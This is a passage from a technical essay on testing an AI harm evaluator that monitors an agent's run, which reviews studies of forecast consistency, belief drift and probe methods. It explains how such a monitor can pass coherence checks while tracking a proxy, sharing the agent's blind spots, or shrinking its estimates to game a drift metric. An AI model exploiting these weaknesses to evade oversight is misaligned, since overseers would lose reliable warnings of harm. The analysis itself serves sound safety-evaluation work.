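The poor result for expected evidence is disappointing, because it is the rule closest to the martingale property. The check may have done poorly because the evidence was often barely relevant. In one example, the forecaster had to estimate the probability that the space industry's annual revenue would exceed $1 trillion if the Democrats won the House of Representatives, and if they didn't. A forecaster can pass this check by ignoring the election. The choice between the database and its copy matters much more to the risk of losing records, so the check might work better there. The result also depends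 on the metric, since the correlation for expected evidence on the forecasting-site questions is 0.77 with the frequentist metric instead of 0.20.

These correlations are uncertain because they come from so few forecasters. The paper lists 15, and the analysis leaves out any that did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. With 14 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.37 to 0.66 for a correlation of 0.20, and about 0.76 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.92. The forecasters were not independent, since many shared a model. General ability may also explain part of the relationship. The models' error rates on a standard test of knowledge correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten rules.

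In a newer study, Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. The average guaranteed profit was 0.002 for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking by coherence was close to the ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence also gave a statistically reliable difference for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for the Brier score. However, the training data of several models extends past the dates of the questions. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both coherent and accurate, which could make the relationship look stronger than it is.

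A model's consistency also depends on how the tester asks. For GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", could make the incoherence ten times larger. An agent's log is full of irrelevant numbers, so a harm evaluator might have the same weakness. Asking all 14 questions about a stock at once removed nearly all the incoherence. A tester who does this may learn only that the model can make a list of numbers add up, not whether its separate answers agree.

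Random variation explains little of the inconsistency in these newer tests. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, it gave the same answer every time for 95% of the questions. Li and colleagues found that Jev's violations of the negation rule were about five times as large as its random variation would produce. They also tested the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Its probabilities for a statement and its opposite missed a total of 1 by 0.29 on average when the researchers read them from its internal scores for "yes" and "no", and by 0.12 when the model wrote them out. Of the written answers, 70% were either 0.05 or 0.95. An evaluator that answers this coarsely can satisfy the negation rule exactly and still be unable to express a risk of one in 1,000.

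### Making forecasts consistent

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve it. The simplest method is *projection*, which replaces the estimates with the nearest set that obeys the rules. Suppose an evaluator gives 0.10 to harm and 0.80 to no harm. Projection raises both by 0.05:

| Outcome | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
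| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.450 | 0.7225 + 0.7225 = 1.445 |
| No harm | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.050 | 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.045 |

The total error falls by 0.005 whatever the outcome. Projection reduces total error in general because every possible outcome is itself a consistent set of answers, and moving the estimates to the nearest consistent set brings them closer to every possible outcome. But it can make an individual estimate less accurate. If the true probability of harm was 0.10, the first answer was right and projection made it wrong.

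Paleka and colleagues tried a related method on GPT-4o mini. For each question, a program generated related questions, asked the model those too, and adjusted all the answers to the consistent prices that the bettor would choose. Repeating the process brought in more questions. These are the results for news questions after four rounds, with lower numbers better throughout:

| Rule enforced | Brier score | Negation violation | Conditional violation | Expected-evidence violation |
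| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.185 | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.015 |
| Negation | 0.201 | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.007 |
| Paraphrase | 0.175 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.012 |
| Expected evidence | 0.173 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.007 |

Enforcing the negation rule nearly eliminated violations of that rule, but it doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Enforcing the expected-evidence rule improved every measure in the table. Paleka and colleagues concluded that enforcing one rule does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules. That conclusion seems fair for an experiment on one small model, although the expected-evidence result is worth testing in a larger experiment.

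Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by also using the reasons behind each forecast. GPT-5.1 first searched the web and answered each question separately. For every original question, another model wrote related ones, such as its opposite and stricter or looser versions. A smaller language model then read the estimates and reasoning for the whole group and gave a new estimate for each question. Its training penalised errors against real outcomes, inconsistency, and distance from the original estimates about equally.

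On 1,587 new questions, this method lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and cut three measures of inconsistency by between 82% and 90%. Yuan and colleagues compared it with simpler methods and with versions that lacked one component. In the table, the "sum" column combines violations of the negation and exclusive-types rules:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in sum violations | Change in implication violations |
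| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Consistency contributed little to the gain in accuracy. The method was about as accurate without the penalty for inconsistency, or without any related questions, and the small differences could easily be chance. Without the reasoning, it was nearly as consistent but lost most of the gain in accuracy. The model seems to have learned from real outcomes how to judge the reasons for a forecast, while the penalty mainly made its answers consistent with each other.

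This helps explain how consistency can accompany accuracy in one experiment and not in another. The forecasters that Paleka and colleagues compared had not been specially trained or corrected to be consistent, so their consistency probably reflected how well they understood the questions. GPT-5.1 became perfectly consistent when told to, and its forecasts got worse. A large inconsistency is thus a good reason to distrust a harm evaluator, but consistency is weak evidence of accuracy once someone has enforced it. It can be weak evidence even without enforcement, since a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. A tester should at least examine the evaluator's answers from before any step that reconciles them.

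Neither study tested harm estimates. Their questions came from forecasting sites, news articles and public datasets, and the correlations may differ for rare harm by an AI agent. Yuan and colleagues' method also needs many known outcomes for training, which the developer of a harm evaluator often lacks. Projection needs none, but in their experiment it improved accuracy less than a third as much.

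## How language models revise their probabilities

Answers that agree with one another at one moment can still drift as a run goes on. Several research groups have used three kinds of experiment to test how language models revise their estimates over time. In the first, the model reasons for longer but learns no new facts. In the second, the researchers add something to its prompt, such as a news story or the result of an experiment. In the third, days pass between estimates, and the model looks up what has happened in the meantime.

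An evaluator that follows an agent is closest to the second case, because its prompt grows by one command and one result at a time. But nobody selects these entries for being interesting. Selection matters because the martingale property averages over everything that could come next, including dull steps. If researchers show a model mostly alarming items, even a coherent estimate will rise on average.

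### Reasoning without new facts

The martingale property should hold even when a model only thinks. If the model could predict that another minute of thought would raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this with a regression across many questions:

later estimate − earlier estimate = β₀ + β₁ × earlier estimate + error

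The *Martingale Score* is the slope β₁, which is zero for a coherent forecaster. If the score is 0.05, the revision from an estimate of 0.9 is on average 0.04 higher than the revision from 0.1, so the estimates spread apart. He and colleagues call this *belief entrenchment*.

He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and conference decisions on whether to accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It was given no special instruction, told to question its own view, or told to argue only for that view. The combinations of model, question source and instruction gave 54 settings for each way of reasoning. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and assigned a probability to each step.

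| Questions | Mean score, step by step | Positive scores, step by step | Statistically significant scores, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Opinions | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

A score of 0.037 is small, but it applies to a single step of reasoning. If every step had the same slope, the gap between two estimates would grow by about 44% over ten steps. However, in a third of the settings, the model was told to argue for its existing view. Without those settings, the forecasting mean is about 0.025.

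### What the slope can establish

A positive slope shows that the earlier and later estimates are inconsistent, but not that the model became entrenched. Suppose a model starts with cautious estimates of 0.4 for some events and 0.6 for others, then revises them to 0.3 and 0.7 after reasoning. If those events happen 30% and 70% of the time, the final estimates are perfectly calibrated, yet the Martingale Score is 1. Something like this may have happened in the experiment, since He and colleagues report a small tendency for estimates to move towards the truth. The three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning also all came from models told to argue only for their existing view, which is odd because that instruction should have produced the most entrenchment.

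A zero slope proves even less. A model that never revises its estimates scores exactly zero, even though those estimates are completely entrenched. A model that raises every estimate by 0.05 also scores zero, because the score leaves out the intercept β₀.

The judge is another weak point. The prompt showed GPT-4o all the steps at once and asked for its own assessment after each one, as an independent observer. The estimates may therefore be GPT-4o's opinions rather than those of the model it was reading, and it could see where the reasoning would end up. Suppose the true estimates are coherent, but the judge lets each earlier estimate slip a fraction k of the way towards the later one. The slope is then

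k(1 − k) × Var(revision) / [Var(earlier estimate) + k² × Var(revision)]

If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the earlier estimates and 0.1 for the revisions, an error of only 10% gives a slope of 0.022. That is nearly the whole forecasting effect once we exclude the settings that encouraged entrenchment. Estimates from other judges, including two people who each rated about 20 problems, had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with GPT-4o's. But these judges did the same task, so they could have made the same error.

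He and colleagues also found that settings with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score just below 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25. The comparison covers 18 settings that share six models and three instructions. An instruction to argue one side could easily make forecasts both more entrenched and less accurate, without one causing the other. He and colleagues adjusted for model and instruction, but 18 settings are too few to support much adjustment. They also acknowledge that they did not show the link for paper decisions. The Martingale Score is a useful warning sign, but this evidence is too weak to justify using it in place of measuring accuracy.

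### Predictions from the model's own continuations

An older test avoids the judge altogether. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results. A language model reads those results and predicts patient 51. Alternatively, it invents results for patients 51 to 99, one after another, and then predicts patient 100. If the order of the patients doesn't matter, the second prediction, averaged over many invented continuations, should equal the first:

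P(next result = z | first n results) = P(kth result from now = z | first n results)

Falck and colleagues ran tests of this kind on simple synthetic data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short continuations, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. They call this drift "introspective hallucination" because the model's predictions change without any new outside information.

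The advantage of this test is that the model generates its own future data, so a wrong belief about the world can't explain the drift. But the recoveries of patients 51 and 100 are different events. For a fixed event, such as patient 100's recovery, the probability implied by the model's continuations can't drift on average, because it is an average over those continuations. The drift instead violates the assumption that the order of the results doesn't matter. In an agent's log the order matters a lot, since deleting a table before a backup is much worse than deleting it afterwards. The findings are therefore a reason to test a harm evaluator, but not evidence that its estimates drift.

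Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for the same drift in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly and read the probability of each option from the model's internal scores. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt at the start removed most of the shift. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model treats its past answers as a summary of its uncertainty. If so, a harm evaluator with its earlier estimates in the prompt may look stable partly because it is using them.

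### New items in the prompt

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compare how models and human forecasters revise their probabilities. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each made up of a yes/no question from the forecasting site Metaculus and a news item. They took each new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened, then searched for the article from the previous week that best matched the comment. The model estimated the probability once without the news and once with it.

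The models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The two larger reasoning models changed their forecasts in the same way as the human forecasters (up, down or not at all) in 35% and 34% of cases, compared with 26% and 22% for versions without reasoning training. When Yuan, Ding and Vlachos asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the reasoning models did better, at 47% and 49%. Giving them every news item since the question opened, instead of only the latest, made both results worse. This is probably the most relevant finding for a harm evaluator, because an agent's log is also a long series of items in chronological order.

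The paper's main conclusion is that the models revise far too little. The larger models often answered "not at all", which supports this, but the numerical evidence is weaker. The typical gap between a model's revision and the human one was about 0.15, but this measure doesn't distinguish moving too little from moving too much. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, so a model that sensibly stayed at 6 when the human forecast rose from 0.60 to 0.62 counted as having missed the direction. The human forecasts went through a formula that turns 0.90 into 0.70, so a model that agreed exactly with the forecasters would have appeared wrong.

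Few studies track how models revise their estimates as real news arrives. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), GPT-5 searches the web and revises its estimates of economic figures until their official release. If the model simply copied published forecasts, its largest revisions should cluster within 24 hours of updates from the Federal Reserve's regional banks, but the paper finds that they did not. Copying can still happen. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), an agent gave a 4% chance that a television episode would include the word "leprechaun", then found a high price on a betting market and moved to 94%. A harm evaluator could do the same with another monitor's alert in the log, and its revision would then partly reflect that monitor's opinion.

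### Newer models and experimental data

The closest match to an evaluator following an agent is a study of simulated chemistry and biology experiments. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a batch of experiments and received the results. After each round, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability the model assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination. The best combination stayed the same, so these were successive estimates of a fixed event. GPT-5-mini saw one round at a time, unlike GPT-4o in the earlier study.

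Akke and colleagues corrected the Martingale Score for noise, which otherwise pushes the slope down. If b_t is the estimate at step t, their corrected score is

Cov(b_{t+1} − b_t, b_{t−1}) / Cov(b_t, b_{t−1})

The correction replaces the current estimate with the one from a step earlier, because the earlier estimate's random error is unrelated to the errors in the revision. In a test on a simulated perfect Bayesian with noise added to its estimates, the ordinary score was −0.035, which would have looked like overreaction, and the corrected score was 0.002, within sampling error of zero.

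Even after the correction, the slope was negative at every step and movement exceeded uncertainty reduction, which means the models overreacted to new data. The first results moved the estimates about three times as much as later ones, and the pattern was the same when Akke and colleagues hid the chemical names or disguised the task completely.

This is the opposite of what He and colleagues found, and noise can't explain the difference, because correcting for it would have made their positive slopes larger. Akke and colleagues think that models become entrenched when they only reason, but overreact when they receive data. That is plausible, but the studies also used different models and judges. Akke and colleagues found the estimates badly overconfident and couldn't tell whether the models or the judge caused this. A judge that treats every passing remark as a firm belief would also make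 a model appear to overreact, and the noise correction removes only errors that average zero and are unrelated between steps.

Other recent studies find both underreaction and overreaction to new information. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models rules and then exceptions to them over several turns, and finds significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that during long games models' beliefs become less coherent and models update them less and less in response to what happens. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), Qwen3-32B overreacts to the latest value when it forecasts a series of numbers, as people do. That test compares revisions with later errors, so it requires known outcomes. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) finds that models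 approximate Bayesian updating fairly well, with deviations that persist even when the prompt tells them to be Bayesian. A tester therefore can't rely on a published correction and has to measure the evaluator on the task it will do.

### Estimates over an agent's run

No published study seems to apply a martingale test to estimates of the probability of harm over an agent's run. One reason may be a lack of suitable data. According to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), existing methods typically assess an agent's confidence only from its final action.

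The closest work is *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026). At every step, the agent writes a number from 0 to 100 for the probability that it will eventually complete its task, given everything so far. Each number refers to the same event, so a tester could check them for drift. However, the estimates concern task completion rather than harm, and they come from the agent itself rather than an independent evaluator.

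Asking about eventual success also avoids a problem with rating each step separately. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose two steps each succeed half the time. A confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for both steps, and multiplying the two gives 0.25. But the agent completes the task half the time if the steps always succeed or fail together, and never if exactly one step fails in every run. Similarly, ratings of each step's danger can't be multiplied into a harm estimate unless each rating takes the earlier steps into account.

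### A protocol for successive harm estimates

A tester should ask the evaluator the same question every time, with the same deadline and the full definition of harm. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes another case, in which an agent estimated a 98% chance that a price would reach $188 because it had already found a high of $189.33. It later learned that only prices after the betting market opened would count, and its estimate fell to 58%, then 47%, then 45%. The early estimate was effectively for a different event. For the database agent, the question might be, "What is the probability that customer records will be permanently lost before midnight, if the agent continues under its present instructions and guards?"

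At each step, the evaluator should see only the log up to that point. It should also do the same amount of reasoning before every estimate. Otherwise the tester may attribute a change to the log when extra reasoning caused it. The evaluator should state its probability as a number, so that no judge has to infer it, and the scale must allow very small probabilities. If an answer is missing, the tester should ask again or leave a gap. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* substitutes 0.5 for missing answers, which is harmless for some purposes, but in a series of harm estimates near 0.01 it would create a jump of +0.49 followed by one of −0.49.

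The tester should choose the steps before seeing any estimates, for example by taking every tenth command or a random selection. Picking steps afterwards because they look interesting creates apparent drift. In the database example, suppose the tester looks at the revision that follows the highest estimate in each run. Even with correct estimates, that revision is −0.08 in the half of runs that go through A and −0.10 in the quarter that go through B1. In the remaining quarter, the highest estimate is the last, so no revision follows it. The evaluator would seem to overreact because every revision the tester looks at is downward.

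To measure noise, the tester should ask for at least two estimates at every step, in separate conversations. The correction used by Akke and colleagues needs only one estimate per step, but it relies on differences between runs at the previous step. It can't be used for the revision from A or B, because every run begins with a true probability of 0.10 and any differences there are noise. Repeating an identical prompt may also miss some of the instability, since irrelevant remarks can change a model's answers. A few of the repeats should therefore vary details unrelated to the risk.

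Finally, the tester should run the evaluator both with and without access to its previous estimates. If the log contains all the evidence, a coherent evaluator will give the same estimates in both versions. The halfway evaluator would give 0.18 at B without seeing its earlier estimate of 0.10, but 0.14 after seeing it, a shift of 0.04 toward the earlier estimate. When the evaluator can see its earlier estimates, an error at one step can carry over to the next, and the usual noise corrections no longer apply. The tester still needs to run this version if the evaluator will see its earlier estimates in practice.

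For the database agent, sampling each estimate twice for each version would take about 3,100 queries, since there are 259 runs with three estimates each. None of the queries requires knowing whether any records were lost.

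## Estimates that are coherent but uninformative or wrong

Suppose a tester follows this protocol for the database agent and finds no drift. The operator might then reason like this:

1. The tests found no drift.
2. The estimates therefore have no drift, so they form a martingale.
3. A martingale between 0 and 1 gives the correct probability of some event at every step.
4. That event is the permanent loss of customer records before midnight, so the estimates are calibrated.
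5. Calibrated estimates of the loss show the operator when to intervene.

Tests can miss drift, especially when harm comes without warning, but more data can fix that. Every martingale gives the correct probability of some event, as the short proof below shows. The argument fails at the next step, because nothing in the estimates shows that this event is the loss of records. Even if it is, calibrated estimates can be useless for deciding when to intervene.

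### Constant and doubled estimates

Each of these three bad evaluators has zero drift at every state:

| State | True harm probability | Always 0.10 | Always 0.40 | Doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| A1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| A2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| B1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
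| B2 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The evaluator that always gives 0.10 is calibrated, since a tenth of all runs end in harm. Its revisions are all zero, so nothing in the log can predict them. But it can't help the operator choose which runs to halt. Suppose the operator can halt only a quarter of 10,000 runs. With the correct estimates, the operator would halt the 2,500 at B2, which prevents about 700 of the 1,000 expected losses. With a constant estimate, the operator has to pick 2,500 runs at random, which prevents about 250.

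The evaluator that always gives 0.40 is wrong by a factor of four, but its revisions are also all zero, so a tester who has only the revisions can't tell it from the first evaluator.

The doubled evaluator is harder to dismiss because its estimates respond to what the agent does. Its possible next estimates average 0.20 from the start, 0.04 from A and 0.36 from B, which match its current estimates at those points. It also passes the movement test. On the first step, the estimate moves by 0.16 in either direction, so the squared movement is 0.0256. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 to an average of 0.1344. On the second step, the squared movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.0208.

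Doubling every estimate preserves the martingale property because the property equates each estimate with an average of the possible next estimates, and doubling changes both sides equally. Adding a constant to every estimate also preserves the property, provided that the results stay between 0 and 1, as does replacing every p with 1 − p. An evaluator that mistakenly reported the probability of a safe run instead of a harmful one would therefore show no drift either.

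Other distortions do cause drift. Suppose an evaluator doubles the odds instead of the probability. It gives 0.182 at the start and then 0.039 or 0.305, which average 0.172, so the drift is about −0.010. A classifier trained on an artificially balanced sample makes this kind of error. But when harm is rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so this error also becomes hard to detect. If every true probability in the example were a hundred times smaller, the drift would shrink from about 5% of the estimate to less than 0.1%.

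### Every martingale forecasts some event

Let p_1, …, p_n be any estimates between 0 and 1 that form a martingale. After the last one, draw a random number U that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is independent of everything in the run. Let W be the event that U is less than p_n. If the last estimate is 0.28, U falls below it with probability 0.28. In general,

P(W | I_n) = p_n

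where I_n is again the information available at step n. At any earlier step t, the law of total expectation and the martingale property give

P(W | I_t) = E[p_n | I_t] = p_t

Every estimate is therefore the exact probability of W given the information at that step. This completes the proof.

Wilkinson and Ferro use the same method for their synthetic outcomes. Economists know a closely related result, which Molavi traces to Kamenica and Gentzkow. If a sequence of beliefs is a martingale under some probability distribution, the beliefs could be those of a Bayesian whose prior was that distribution.

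W is artificial, but an ordinary event can play the same role. Suppose that half of all lost records are restored from a backup before midnight, whichever state the run passed through. The probability of any loss, permanent or temporary, is then twice the probability of a permanent loss. The doubled evaluator gives the correct probability of any loss at every step, and its only mistake may be estimating that instead of the probability of a permanent loss.

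The example also shows that coherence requires little. An evaluator gives seven estimates, one for each state. It can choose any numbers between 0 and 1 for the last four states, which are the closest to the outcome, and averaging then determines the other three estimates.

Errors at the last states also determine the errors at earlier ones. According to the formula of Fujimoto and colleagues, the error of an estimate with no drift equals the average error at the next states, so a coherent evaluator's errors can't shrink on average as the run goes on. For the doubled evaluator, the mean squared error against the true probability grows from 0.0100 at the start to 0.0164 at A or B and 0.0216 at the last state. Its Brier score stays at 0.100 because the growing error cancels the benefit of the information it gains. This score is worse than the 0.090 of the evaluator that always gives 0.10, even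 though the doubled estimates rank the runs as well as the correct ones do.

### Proxies, missing paths and shared blind spots

A real evaluator is unlikely to forecast a random number, but it could easily forecast something that resembles harm. The next table shows two possibilities:

| State | True harm probability | Forecasts deletions | Ignores one path to harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
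| A (copy) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| B (live database) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| A1 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| A2 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| B1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| B2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The first evaluator estimates the probability of a *proxy*, an event that is easier to recognise than harm and often accompanies it. Here the proxy is the deletion of a large table. In this example, the agent deletes tables freely when it works on a copy of the database and is more careful with the live one. The estimates are coherent and perfectly calibrated for deletions, but they are higher for the copy, where there is less danger. At A or B, they rank a harmful run above a harmless one only 28% of the time, much worse than chance. An operator who halted the runs with the highest estimates would stop the agent mostly when it was working on the copy.

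The second evaluator understands what harm is but overlooks one way it can happen. Suppose the risk of 0.28 at B2 consists of 0.08 from a mistaken deletion and 0.20 from a script that overwrites the live tables. The evaluator considers only deletions, so it gives 0.08 at both B1 and B2, and therefore 0.08 at B and 0.05 at the start. These estimates are correct for loss through deletion but leave out half of all losses.

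A logical check can sometimes reveal this omission. If the tester asks about the script, the evaluator may recognise the danger and give a probability of 0.20 for loss caused by the script. Its probabilities for the two types of loss then add up to 0.28, which contradicts its total of 0.08. But the tester has to think of the script first, and an evaluator that believes the script is harmless will answer 0 and pass the check.

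The agent and the evaluator can also miss the same error, particularly if both run on the same language model. Suppose a configuration error labels the live database as a copy. Both the agent and the evaluator trust the label, so the evaluator gives 0.02 when the true probability is 0.18. It then mistakes B1 for A1 and B2 for A2, so its next estimate is 0 or 0.04. These average 0.02, so there is no drift. A second evaluator built on the same model would probably agree with the first, which would make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

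If the evaluator discovered the mistake during the run, perhaps because new customer orders kept appearing in the "copy", its estimate would jump. Over many such runs, the tester would find upward drift. The tests can therefore reveal an error only if the evaluator corrects it before the log ends.

### Arbitrary features that satisfy consistency conditions

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to find out what a language model knows from its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no correct answers for training. It takes a yes/no question and makes two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". A *probe*, a small function of the activations, gives each version a probability of being true.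 Training adjusts the probe to minimise

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term enforces the negation rule. A probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.5 would satisfy that rule, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, which is zero only if the probe gives one of the two answers a probability of zero. They argued that few features of a language model other than truth would satisfy such conditions.

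The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues then proved, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), that a probe can satisfy these conditions without tracking truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, so the probe has a perfect score. As with the martingale result, satisfying the conditions shows only that the probe tracks some property.

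The proof shows that such probes exist but leaves open whether training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. The probes were supposed to learn whether a review was positive, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%), and many had learned to detect the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer. They also found that a standard statistical method made similar predictions without using the negation rule, which suggests that consistency contributed little to the original success.

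Later methods have worked better, but they still depend on which feature is most prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that obey simple logical rules and that the model can predict from one another. Fine-tuning on these labels matched fine-tuning on correct ones in tests of truthfulness and mathematics. To show the method's limits, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because logical rules could not reveal a preference that the model had no reason to consider. Wen and colleagues also asked people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written, and the people's answers were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct.

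*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on harder data. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In a test closer to harm evaluation, the methods had to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. Canavan and colleagues found that no method did reliably well on such challenges, and that combining several predictors or adding labelled examples of an easier task only partly helped.

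Unlike these probes, a harm evaluator answers a question in words, which a capable model will usually understand. But an agent's log contains prominent opinions, including the agent's own view that its actions are safe. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many other people and agents, and those beliefs can be coherent too. If the evaluator adopts the agent's view of the risk, its estimates may be as coherent as the agent's beliefs and share their errors.

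### Training for consistency

A developer who rewards an evaluator for low drift makes these problems worse, because the easiest way to reduce drift is to change the estimates less. If we move all the halfway evaluator's estimates halfway towards 0.10, its drift shrinks from −0.02 to −0.01 at A and from +0.02 to +0.01 at B. This cuts the squared drift by three-quarters, but the evaluator still updates as badly as before, and its estimate at B2 falls from 0.21 to 0.155, further below the true probability of 0.28. If training keeps shrinking the estimates in this way, the evaluator ends up giving the same estimate every time.

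Choosing the candidate evaluator with the least drift has the same effect, since it favours candidates that barely respond to the log. A better measure is the squared drift as a share of the average squared revision. For the halfway evaluator, this is 0.0004/0.0017, or about 24%, on the second step, and shrinking the estimates doesn't change it. For a constant evaluator, the share is 0/0, so the tester can at least see that there is nothing to measure.

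Burns and colleagues' second term is a different remedy, but it would make these estimates worse. It penalises every probability other than 0 and 1, so an evaluator that correctly gives 0.10 to harm and 0.90 to no harm receives a penalty of 0.01, while one that always gives 0 to harm and 1 to no harm receives none. The term was designed for questions with definite answers. When harm is rare, it would train the evaluator to ignore the risk.

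Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to exploit the measure. They suggest training against an adversary that looks for questions the forecaster will answer inconsistently, which should make it harder for the model to learn a few rules by rote. However, the adversary can find only contradictions, and an evaluator that consistently forecasts "any loss" instead of "permanent loss" may not contradict itself.

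### What many checks can rule out

Defenders of consistency checks can reply that passing many checks is much harder than passing one. Paleka and colleagues expect that it would require a consistent model of the world. Their ten rules partly support this. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of them, including negation, implication and expected evidence. But it fails both conditional rules, because 0.50 × 0.50 is not 0.50, and one of the rules for questions containing "or".

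Different checks can also test different abilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether language models' stated probabilities account for their decisions, and separately whether those probabilities obey the law of iterated expectation, the basis of the martingale property. Models that did well on the first test did not necessarily do well on the second, which is a good reason to use both, especially if the evaluator also decides when to halt the agent.

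Passing many checks is evidence against guesswork and patchy reasoning, but a consistent model of the world can still be wrong. Every probability distribution satisfies all the logical rules, including one in which the overwriting script is harmless. More checks of the same kind can't rule out that distribution, because estimates based on it are consistent.

The tester can catch more faulty evaluators by including states where the answer is certain. A loss is impossible at A1, so the correct estimate there is 0. The evaluators that always give 0.10 or 0.40 fail this test, as does the one that forecasts deletions, which gives 0.30. The doubled evaluator and the one that overlooks the script both give 0 and pass.

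If almost every run ended in a state like this, coherence would be much more valuable. Suppose an evaluator has no drift and is exactly right at the last state in 95% of runs. Its error at the start is the average of its errors at the end, so it can't exceed 0.05. But in the database example, only a quarter of runs end in a state where the answer is obvious. And for harm that occurs once in 20,000 runs, even an error of 0.05 would be a thousand times the true probability.

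### Reporting movement beside drift

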